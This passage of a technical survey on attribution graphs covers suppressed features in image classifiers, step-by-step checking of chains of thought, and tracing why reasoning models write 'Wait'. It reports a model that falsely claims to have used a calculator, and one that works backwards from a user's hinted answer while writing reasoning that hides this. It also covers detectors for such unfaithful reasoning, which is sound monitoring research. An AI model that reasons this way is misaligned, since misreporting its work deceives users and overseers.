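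They add a way to look for the concept without guessing it. They search for the inputs that drive a neuron lowest, whereas researchers usually visualise what a neuron detects by finding the inputs that activate it most. They measure the neuron before the step that turns negative values into zero, because after that step an input that suppresses the neuron looks the same as an unrelated one.

### Experiments with image models

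The simplest test used a small network that Hesse and colleagues built by hand, based on a model of motion detection in flies. One output responds to movement from left to right and subtracts movement from right to left. A standard attribution method highlighted only the left-to-right movement. Non-target attribution also highlighted the right-to-left movement, with a negative sign.

A two-layer network was trained on 20,000 small images to decide whether a green pixel was present. Its output for "no green pixel" had learned a negative connection from green. On images without green, the standard method highlighted the red and blue pixels, which carry no information about the right answer. Non-target attribution picked out the green pixel on images that had one.

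In both tests the researchers knew the answer beforehand. For a more realistic case, they took three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in the last main layer, they found the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or one of the patches that activated the unit least.

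| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation, no patch | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| With a random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| With a least-activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Units with a significant effect | 512 of 512 | 2,036 of 2,048 | 615 of 768 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, patches with low activation cause a much larger drop than random patches do. This shows that they actively suppress the units, since patches that were merely irrelevant should act like random ones. The effect is smaller in ViT-B/16, a transformer, where the researchers also had to measure activation differently.

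It is less clear whether this suppression matters for the final answer. When the researchers pasted eight least-activating patches into images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, its answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal also gives the model positive evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed the patches only to decrease activations, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases with the least-activating patches and 3.5% with random ones, so most of the original effect came from what the patches added. The researchers regard the smaller effect as a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one unit per image.

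In the last experiment, which has the most practical interest, Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case had a colourful patch and no malignant case did. An existing correction penalises the model for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The model can still treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, so the researchers added a second penalty, based on the malignant score for benign images. They tested each version on one set of images with no patches and another where only the malignant cases had them.

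| Training | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, patches on malignant cases |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for using presence | 77% | 41% |
| Penalties for presence and absence | 81% | 59% |

A model trained on data without the bias also reached 81% on images with no patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that they removed the bias. The second column suggests that some bias remained, because even with both penalties the model recognised only 43% of malignant lesions that had a patch.

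### What this means for language models

All these results concern image models. *What is Missing?* proposes non-target attribution for language models as future work, to reveal which concepts inhibit a predicted token. Nobody has shown that encoded absences are as widespread in language models as they seem to be in ImageNet classifiers.

Individual examples exist. Lindsey and colleagues in effect performed a non-target attribution when they traced the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt. The gate features in Gemma3-27B also fit the definition, because they were most active when researchers had injected no concept. In both cases, the researchers had already chosen the comparison.

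A missing refusal may involve a feature that promotes compliance by default and turns off only when the model detects harm. The graph of a compliant answer would then show the feature's default inputs but none related to harm. To see what should have turned the feature off, a researcher could trace it on a similar request that the model refused.

Choosing that request is harder than choosing a picture, because an image classifier has a fixed list of classes with labelled examples, while the text that would have suppressed a given feature could be almost anything. Non-target attribution also roughly doubled the computation for the skin lesions, which have only two classes, and the overhead grows with the number of classes.

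For ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues shortened the search by computing attributions only on images containing the ten patches that activated each unit least. These images had clearly more negative attribution than random ones (178 against 112, on average). The equivalent for a language model would be to search a large body of text for passages that push a compliance feature furthest below its threshold. This would not require guessing what the feature responds to, but it would find only suppressors that occur in the chosen text.

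## Checking a chain of thought one step at a time

The contrastive targets in the last section explain a choice at one position in the output. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, may contain hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each can affect later ones.

An attribution graph traces an output token back to the tokens before it, which is a natural place to stop if a person wrote them. In a chain of thought, the model wrote most of those tokens, so each one it wrote needs its own graph.

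Suppose someone asks a model how many pencils are left from 3 boxes of 12 after 4 go missing. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 4 = 32", then "The answer is 32". The graph for the final "32" may show only that the model copied it from the line before, which makes it less informative than the graphs for the earlier steps. The graph for the "32" in the second line traces it back to "36" and "4", and a third graph explains the "36".

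Each graph also leaves out part of the explanation. If each one explains 80% of what produced its token, two graphs chained together explain 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and each additional graph lowers the share.

| Links | Explained, at 80% per link | Needed per link to explain 80% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 95.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.9% |

The 80% is an assumption, and it is probably too high. In the illustrative graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens. At that rate, about 8% would remain after five links. The calculation also assumes that each step depends only on the one before. If an answer draws on several earlier steps, losing track of one may matter less.

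A model can work out a result early in a chain of thought and use it later, through attention, without writing it down. The attribution graph for the later token can show this. A full account of the chain of thought would have to follow both this route and the one through the written words.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Thought Anchors* that standard interpretability methods study a single forward pass, the computation behind one token, and are of limited use for reasoning that takes many passes. In a post about the paper, Bogdan and Macar add that reasoning models choose their tokens by random sampling. A graph might explain why a token had a probability of 30%, but whether the model wrote that token depended on chance.

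Reading a graph for every token would take far too long. Lindsey and colleagues estimate one to two hours per graph, so a 1,000-token chain would take at least 1,000 hours. They also put the chance that a graph gives satisfying insight at one in four. If that chance applied to each graph independently, five graphs in a row would all give satisfying insight about once in a thousand attempts.

Some researchers analyze whole chains of thought by using tokens or sentences as units, and others graph only what reasoning training changed in a model. The studies below keep the original kind of attribution graph and either pick one decisive token or use a classifier to interpret the graphs.

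### One decisive number

Lindsey and colleagues examined three short chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it did so by computing the square root of 64, so the written reasoning was faithful, meaning it reflected how the model reached its answer.

In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It claimed to use a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. But the graph is incomplete, and they acknowledge that the model may have done work they could not see, such as favouring likely digits, since the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

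In the third example, the model needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it gave as the cosine. The written reasoning presented the steps in the opposite order, starting with the cosine and multiplying it by 5 to reach the answer.

Two tests support this account. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5, the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought in the cosine problem consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested, while in the square root problem the model always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. The second test needs only altered prompts, so anyone who already suspected that the model was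 following the hint could have run it without a graph.

These cases were tractable because each graph had to explain only one number. In the third, the written reasoning and the internal computation diverge at the 0.8, and the short text before it contains both the suggested 4 and the multiplication by 5. A single graph could trace the 0.8 back to the hint, so nothing was lost in joining several graphs. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find. In longer reasoning, a decisive token can be much harder to identify, as Tan and colleagues found when they looked for usable pairs of wrong and right tokens.

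Even in the short example, the graph does not explain why the model used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for flattering the user or for using hints were involved, but the graph does not show this step because the attention patterns are frozen. They suggest looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts, which a classifier could detect automatically.

### Finding wrong steps with a classifier

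*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) describes Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which builds an attribution graph for each step and uses a classifier to predict from measurements of that graph whether the step is correct. Incorrect steps are not necessarily unfaithful. The paper compares the graph to an execution trace, the record of a program's operations that a developer might inspect to find a bug.

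The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a separate transcoder for each of its 32 layers and 131,072 features per transcoder. On each token, a transcoder keeps its 128 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Training the transcoders took 10 billion tokens of text and 32 H200 processors.

Zhao and colleagues then used the circuit-tracer library to compute a graph at the last token of each step. Each graph had at most 4,096 feature nodes, which is the number of features that can be active on a single token (128 in each of 32 layers). A problem and partial solution of 100 tokens could have about 410,000 active features, so a graph would include at most 1% of them.

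After pruning each graph, Zhao and colleagues took three kinds of measurement. Some describe the graph as a whole, such as how many features remain and how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others describe the graph's nodes, such as the average and maximum values of the features, their influence scores and how many are active in each layer. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely connected it is and how short the path is from the prompt to the output. They suggest that a long or missing path may mean the model is ignoring the prompt.

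The classifier, which combines many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether a step is wrong. The numbers contain almost no information about what the features represent. For example, the classifier can learn that errors tend to occur when one feature has an unusually high value, but not that the feature represents multiplication.

### How well it detects errors

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged whether each step was correct. For the logic and arithmetic problems, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value, and the researchers kept only steps where both checks agreed.

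They also discarded every step after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step may calculate correctly from a wrong number, and it's unclear how to label such a step. In a check of about 700 steps, human annotators agreed with each other on 87.3% and with the judge on 84.1%, and most disagreements came after an error. Dropping these steps makes the labels more reliable but removes every example of a mistake spreading to later steps.

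| | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Incorrect steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Correct steps CRV flags when it catches 95% of errors | 79% | 37% | 80% |

AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a method gives a random incorrect step a higher error score than a random correct one, so 50 is no better than guessing. CRV scored higher than all ten methods it was compared with, which used the model's output probabilities or its internal activity without a graph. Its advantage on arithmetic persisted as the expressions grew from five operators to ten.

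Because errors are rare, even a classifier with a good AUROC can raise many false alarms. In 1,000 arithmetic steps, about 12 are wrong. If the classifier caught 95% of them, it would also flag about 366 correct steps, so only about 3% of the steps it flagged would be errors. On GSM8K, about 8% of flagged steps would be errors, barely better than the 6.6% from picking steps at random. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors.

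The comparison may also have been too easy for CRV. Two of the other methods were probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity, and they scored only 53 to 56. On two of the three datasets, the probes worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had done any computation, so they probably found little useful information. Better probes might have come closer to CRV.

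### What the classifier detects

The shape of the graph mattered least to the classifier. When Zhao and colleagues left out the measurements of shape, the AUROC on arithmetic fell from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out the measurements of individual nodes lowered it to 88.3. Much of the classifier's success on this task therefore comes from how strongly features are active and how much influence they have.

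A graph built at the last token of a step explains what the model will write next, by which point any mistake in the step has already been written. The researchers also tried building the graph at the last token of the previous step. The AUROC fell to 68.7 on logic and 86.0 on arithmetic, but stayed at about 70 on GSM8K.

These scores are surprisingly high given that the model had not yet written the step. The earlier graph may contain the beginnings of a bad plan, or the classifier may only be detecting that the next step is difficult. Detecting difficulty could also explain some of CRV's success with completed steps.

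The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

A classifier trained on logic did slightly worse than guessing on GSM8K, and so did one trained on GSM8K and tested on logic. A classifier trained on all three datasets did nearly as well on arithmetic as one trained only on arithmetic, and slightly better on GSM8K than one trained only on GSM8K. So one classifier can learn to recognise several kinds of error, but it seems to need labelled examples of each. This makes it less useful for auditing, where the most worrying errors may be of a kind that nobody has labelled.

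### Correcting two mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also used flagged steps to look for the causes of errors. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the sum by 7 before adding the second 7, getting 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the measurements that mattered most to the classifier pointed to an unusually high feature value in a late layer. The researchers found a last-layer feature in the graph associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero just before the mistake, the model added the 7 first and got 147.

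In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly calculated that the expression in brackets equals 41 but then subtracted 41 from −1, which gave −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These interventions show that the features can affect whether the model makes the mistake, but a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output. Setting it to zero in the first case may therefore have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely, which would not explain why the model ignored the brackets. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and give no success rate for such corrections.

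The three datasets contain about 291,000 steps, far more than people could check by reading graphs. But Zhao and colleagues say CRV needs orders of magnitude more computation than methods without graphs, and they present it as a scientific tool, not a practical verifier. They avoided reasoning models, whose searching and backtracking would make individual steps harder to study. The solutions were short, with about seven steps per problem in the sample that people checked.

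### Comparing the circuit with the text

A correct step can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. If the user's suggestion in the cosine problem had been right, the model could have worked backwards from it and written a chain of thought with no mistakes. CRV isn't designed to detect this kind of misrepresentation.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, by Shen, Tan and colleagues, presents CIE-Scorer, a detector for unfaithful chains of thought. It uses the same Llama model and the transcoders from CRV, but saves computation by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence.

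To choose the tokens, the software first discards those the model was nearly certain to write. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model finish the sentence again. It then measures how much the meaning of the sentence changed and how much the model's later predictions changed, and combines the two into a necessity score. A token's importance is

importance = necessity × (1 + β × uncertainty)

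where necessity and uncertainty are on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is usually 0.5. A token with a necessity of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.8 therefore gets 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. The software keeps the highest-scoring tokens in each sentence, traces back from the last of them and includes only features on the chosen tokens.

A neural network turns each sentence's circuit into a vector, which represents the internal computation. A second vector, which represents the written sentence, is the average of the model's activity at layer 15 over the sentence's tokens. CIE-Scorer builds one graph from each set of vectors, with sentences as nodes. It links each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors, then finds the best match between the two graphs. The remaining gap is

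gap = α × (difference in links) + (1 − α) × (difference in content)

where α is 0.4 or 0.5. If the gap is above a set threshold, CIE-Scorer classifies the chain of thought as unfaithful.

The gap is a less direct measure than it sounds, because both sets of vectors come from inside the model. The software never compares the circuit with what a person would understand from the text. The networks are also trained on human labels, to make the gap small for chains that annotators labelled faithful and large for those they labelled unfaithful. These labels rest on observable signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer already chosen, and could be wrong about what the model computed.

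Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on logic questions, questions about common misconceptions, algebra problems and biomedical questions. The table shows the share of chains that each method classified correctly.

| | Logic | Misconceptions | Algebra | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIE-Scorer | 69.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| CRV | Out of memory | 68.0% | 63.0% | Out of memory |
| Language model as judge | 52.9% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 70.2% |

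CIE-Scorer was the most accurate method on all four sets. Its lead was smaller on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, where it beat the best competitor by 1.4 to 4.2 points. The paper's text gives the accuracy gain on the algebra problems as 5.4 points, but its results table shows 3.3.

Average accuracy over the four datasets fell from 75.5% to 65.5% when Shen and colleagues chose tokens by uncertainty alone, and to 69% when they used necessity alone. Compared with CRV, the full method cut peak memory use by about half and the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69%. It also reduced running time by 68% on the misconceptions and 47% on the algebra problems. All the experiments ran on one A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

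The two parts of the gap, content and links, seem to reflect different problems. When the reasoning justified an answer chosen in advance, the gap was mostly in content (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.22 for links). When the steps did not properly support one another, the gap was mostly in links (0.61, against 0.24 for content). This could help a researcher decide what kind of problem to look for in a flagged chain.

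CIE-Scorer also transferred better than CRV in some cases. When trained on biomedical questions, it did about as well on logic questions as a version trained on logic. It transferred much less well to or from algebra, with most F1 scores less than half those of a detector trained on the test task.

### How one step leads to another

Both methods can flag a suspicious step or chain without anyone reading a graph, which could save researchers a lot of time. But neither shows how one step led to another. CRV treats each step's graph separately. CIE-Scorer leaves features from earlier sentences out of each circuit, and it links sentences by their order and similarity, not by tracing how one affects another.

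A more direct way to test a link is to change a written step and check whether the next one changes too. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers. When they changed one number in a written step, such as 511 to 611, the result that followed changed to match only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model just had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

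When the researchers let the model continue after an altered step, it usually corrected the error explicitly. It did so in 73.3% of a sample of 60 chains that they labelled by hand, and it carried the error through to the answer in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding a step that compensated for the error or by ignoring what it had written.

The model may depend on a written step in normal use but stop relying on it once someone alters it. Kang and colleagues tested this by freezing the attention patterns, as attribution graphs do. When the frozen patterns came from undisturbed runs, the model relied on the altered number more than it did when attention could adapt. Freezing attention could therefore make a written step look more important than it normally is.

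A step that looks essential can also contribute little. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes replacing a model's entire chain with an ellipsis or inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. It reports that, on its tasks, models often justified an answer they had already settled on.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it reasons first. During reasoning, removing only the features common to both sets had nearly the same effect as removing every feature in the reasoning set. On the tasks tested, the computation that mattered seems to have been largely the same with or without the written steps.

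How much a written step matters also depends on how hard the problem is. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They tested three models, including the Llama model used for CRV, on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The harder a task was for a model, the more closely the model followed the altered step.

This makes step-by-step checks harder to use for monitoring. On an easy problem, a flagged mistake may not affect the answer, because the model doesn't use its written reasoning. On a hard problem, the mistake is more likely to matter, but Jia and Mu warn that it can spread through the later steps before a monitor can intervene.

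## The word "Wait": tracing only what reasoning training changed

Much of the computation behind a token in a chain of thought handles grammar, notation and arithmetic, most of which the model could do before reasoning training. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) leaves this shared computation out of the attribution graph and traces only what the training changed.

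They compare two open models with 7 billion parameters each. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialises in mathematics. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is the same model after DeepSeek trained it further on 800,000 samples from R1, its larger reasoning model. Training a small model to imitate a larger one is called distillation.

### Training an adapter

An ordinary transcoder replaces an MLP layer. A transcoder adapter keeps the base model's MLP and adds a correction to it:

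base MLP(x) + adapter(x) ≈ reasoning MLP(x)

If the base MLP writes 5 in some direction and the reasoning model's MLP writes 7, the adapter only has to add the missing 2. Where the two MLPs' outputs match, all the adapter's features can stay at zero.

Hu and colleagues build a replacement model by swapping each of the reasoning model's 28 MLP layers for the base model's MLP plus an adapter. Each adapter has 8,192 features, which makes about 229,000 in total. The attention layers and token embeddings still come from the reasoning model. They train only the adapters, using 50,000 responses (about 380 million tokens) from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Most of the responses are about mathematics.

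At each training step, the software runs the reasoning model and the replacement model on the same text. It penalises differences between their next-token probabilities and between their residual streams after each layer. It also penalises active features, as in ordinary transcoder training. Finally, it takes the residual stream of one model after a randomly chosen layer, runs it through the remaining layers of the other, and penalises any difference from the reasoning model's predictions. When Hu and colleagues left out this last penalty, the residual streams still matched closely, but the adapter's layers worked less well when combined with the reasoning model's layers.

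The five adapters they trained have between 0.1 and 10 active features per layer on an average token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. For most of their analysis, they used the adapter with 1.4 active features per layer, or about 39 per token across all layers. A 1,100-token response would have about 43,000 feature nodes before pruning with this adapter, and over 600,000 with 20 active features per layer.

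Each adapter feature represents something that the reasoning model's MLPs compute and the base model's do not, but the concept it responds to isn't necessarily new. For example, a feature active on the word "therefore" may read a representation the base model already had and use it in a new way.

### How closely the adapters match the reasoning model

Hu and colleagues measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's, across 5 million tokens that the reasoning model had generated.

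| | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid (reasoning model with the base MLPs) | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

The last row shows roughly the best an adapter could achieve, because retraining the MLPs directly involves no sparse features. Even the sparsest adapter closes most of the gap between the hybrid and this limit. The predictions also diverged less with adapters in only some layers than with adapters in all of them, which suggests that later layers were not compensating for errors in earlier ones.

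Responses generated with the adapters were about as long as the reasoning model's on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They ranged from around 4,000 tokens on the easiest mathematics set to 13,000 on the hardest. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

The hybrid showed little sign of reasoning and averaged about 1,200 tokens per response, so the changes to attention and embeddings are not enough to produce the behaviour. Its responses were short partly because 31.6% of them fell into repetitive text, and Hu and colleagues cut these off where the repetition began. They did the same to 8.3% of responses from the adapter with 1.4 active features per layer, but to only 0.2% from the reasoning model.

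### What the features respond to

To find out what reasoning training changed, Hu and colleagues used a language model to classify 7,000 of the adapter's features, based on the tokens they promote and the texts that activate them most. About 48% looked like general language features, such as those for punctuation and common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% were related to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or revisiting an assumption.

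The researchers suggest that reasoning training may have worked more by increasing the model's domain knowledge than by adding new ways of reasoning. The feature count is weak evidence for this. They call it a rough proxy, and it gives a feature that hardly matters the same weight as one that controls the length of every response. The adapters were also trained only on text about mathematics, code and science, where technical features would be common anyway.

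The feature labels are also imperfect. An automated test used each feature's description to identify texts that activated the feature. Its accuracy was 82% to 84% for the texts that activated the feature most strongly, but 69% to 73% for a random sample of activating texts, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why the model wrote "Wait"

The main example is a competition problem that asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 equals b + 7 and 97 equals 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so b can only be 21 or 49. After about 1,100 tokens of reasoning, the replacement model correctly gave the sum as 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

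The graph for this token has nodes for token embeddings, adapter features and output logits, but none for the base model's computation. An ordinary attribution graph is meant to account for everything that the MLPs contribute. Here, the base MLPs only connect the nodes, so an edge between two adapter features can include effects that pass through several base layers. Because those layers are nonlinear, Hu and colleagues calculate the edges with relevance propagation, the method that Tan, Zhang and colleagues used to trace logit differences.

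The graph also needs no error nodes, because the replacement model wrote the response. Tracing a response that the original reasoning model wrote would require them. Strictly speaking, the graph therefore explains only why the replacement model wrote "Wait".

The largest contributions come from "hesitation output features", which directly promote words such as "Wait". These receive input from very few other adapter features, mainly "template features", which are active only on the prompt's formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The rest of the hesitation features' input comes from the token embeddings through the base model. Earlier hesitation words in the response also have some direct influence on the "Wait" logit, probably because the base model tends to repeat patterns in a text.

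Hu and colleagues think the reliance on base computation supports an earlier result from a different pair of models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activity of Llama-3.1-8B that made DeepSeek's distilled version of that model backtrack more often, but did not make Llama itself backtrack. The direction hardly promotes the word "wait" directly, so it seems to represent something more abstract that the distilled model learned to use. It can't be the whole mechanism, though, because it was often present when the model did not backtrack.

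Hu and colleagues point out that the proposed answer, "70", has no meaningful influence on "Wait" in their graph, and that no adapter feature appears to check the answer or express uncertainty. They found similar graphs when the model wrote "Wait" midway through its reasoning and when a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused it.

The missing influence from "70" is more informative than the absence of checking features. If the base layers had checked the number, the edges that run through them should have led back to that token, although the base model could have drawn on earlier steps instead of the final number. The absence of checking features shows only that training did not add any to the MLPs, since a check by the base model would have no node.

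Template features may make the model more likely to hesitate in general, but they can't explain why it hesitated after this particular sentence, because they are active at the same positions in every conversation. The hesitation here must have come mainly from the base model's processing of the text, which the graph doesn't show.

### Removing and adding the features

A few graphs aren't enough to establish that these features matter in general, so Hu and colleagues searched the whole adapter for both kinds. They found 4,812 hesitation output features, which they defined as features with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most. They also found 811 template features, which had at least 80% of their strongest examples at the same position in the chat format. Together these make up about 2.4% of the adapter's features.

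They then removed the features from the full adapter or added them to the hybrid, and counted how often the model wrote "wait".

| | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without hesitation and template features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | Near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 8.2 |

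Removing features chosen for promoting hesitation words unsurprisingly makes those words rarer, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Adding them is a better test. Changing both groups together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which supports the connection between them in the graph. Changing 50,000 random features had less effect than changing these 5,623.

Removing both groups shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME25, the hardest mathematics set. Much of the hesitation therefore seems unnecessary on most of these problems, though some may help on the hardest ones.

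All these tests used the replacement model. Hu and colleagues also suppressed the features in the original reasoning model, by adding copies of them with the output reversed and halved. They halved the output because reversing it at full strength made the text incoherent. With the halved output, responses became shorter and accuracy fell slightly. This is the most direct evidence that the account also holds for the model DeepSeek released.

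### Habit or error check?

The graph and the ablations suggest that "Wait" is largely a stylistic habit. But the word could also depend on a check that the base model performs. If the hesitation features just responded to its result, a difference graph would look much the same.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers give a model the beginning of a solution, with or without an inserted arithmetic error, and record whether it soon writes a hesitation word. A version of the open model OLMo-3, trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts at problems, wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the beginnings with an error and 25.4% of those without, so in that model the word carries information about mistakes. Running the same test on DeepSeek's distilled model while recording its hesitation features would show whether those features also respond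 to errors.

In the same research, fine-tuning on reasoning texts introduced "wait" in 13 of 14 models whose base did not use it. Reinforcement learning alone did so in only 1 of 18 runs. DeepSeek's distilled model probably learned to use the word by imitating R1. The features behind it may therefore partly reflect R1's style, which is a reason not to generalise from this one model.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, also found a difference between reinforcement learning and distillation. They steered base models towards particular kinds of reasoning step at moments chosen with the reasoning model's help. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has,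 while distillation also changes the behaviours themselves. They add that their steering vectors may simply work less well for distilled models. If the conclusion is right, an adapter for a model trained by reinforcement learning might contain quite different features from an adapter for a distilled model.

### What stays outside the graph

A difference graph requires access to the model from before reasoning training, which developers do not always release. Even with the base model, researchers may find that it already does what they want to explain. According to Kou and colleagues, OLMo-3's base model wrote "wait" about 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens before any reinforcement learning. An adapter trained on the difference would explain why the rate later rose to 12.4, but much of the original mechanism would be in the shared layers.

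Changes to attention are missing too, because the replacement model takes its attention layers from the reasoning model. The hybrid shows that these changes can't produce the reasoning behaviour alone, but they may still be important. Together with changes to embeddings and other parameters outside the MLPs, they reduced the rate of differing tokens from 39.2% to 28.5%.

Researchers who need the shared computation can build full graphs of both models and compare them. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this for Gemma-2-2B before and after an edit to a single fact. It also fine-tunes the transcoder on the edited model and applies it to the unedited one, to see which differences come from retraining the transcoder. Researchers can also adapt an existing transcoder to the fine-tuned model, as *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) does for medical reasoning.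 Both approaches produce the large graphs that a transcoder adapter avoids.

Each graph still explains only one token, and a response of 7,800 tokens contains about 43 instances of "wait", at a rate of 5.5 per 1,000. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by using a few graphs to form a hypothesis and then testing it on whole responses. This method works for a frequent word that software can count, but it would be much harder to use for a decision the model makes only once.

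## Attribution across a whole chain of thought with tokens and sentences as units

Some researchers leave out the model's internal features so that they can trace a long response all at once, without building a graph for every token. Their nodes are the tokens or sentences of the prompt and the response, and an edge shows how strongly an earlier piece of text influenced a later one. A text of 150 sentences has about 11,000 pairs of sentences, few enough to compute in full and display as a grid. The graph shows that one sentence influenced another, but not what the model computed in between.

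The term "attribution graph" can mislead. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses it for a graph of text units, while Ameisen and colleagues use it for a graph of features. Readers who see the term in a paper about reasoning should check what the nodes are.

### A generated token is both output and input

A model writes each token of its reasoning as output and then reads it as input for every later token. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that asking which tokens explain "the output" is therefore ambiguous. An attribution claim has to state the output and score it explains, how the model generates text, what stays fixed and which tokens may receive credit.

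For example, suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" did much to help the model predict it as the next token, but the part of the prompt that accounts for it is "black". The same attribution method can give either result, depending on whether it can assign credit to the model's own words.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt did not matter because most of the credit falls on the model's own words. For example, if a summary contains a false statement and the attribution points to the words the model wrote just before it, a developer might blame the model's way of generating text when a passage in the source document caused the error.

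Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, to OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 factual questions. The answers had at most 16 tokens, but the model's own earlier tokens still received 29% of the credit, compared with 25% for the question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When only prompt tokens could receive credit, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed. These figures come from a single method and very short answers, so they are weak evidence of how credit would be split in a long chain of thought.

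### Passing credit back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz want to trace an answer back to the prompt while accounting for the reasoning in between. Earlier methods attribute the answer directly to the prompt and discard the credit on generated text. In the earlier example about pencils, nearly all the credit for the last sentence, "The answer is 32", goes to the generated line "36 − 4 = 32", so direct attribution would discard nearly all of it.

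Their framework, CAGE, starts with any existing attribution method and measures how each generated sentence depends on all the text before it. It then imposes two constraints. Edges can only run from earlier text to later generated text, and the weights into each generated sentence must be non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose the pencil problem has these weights:

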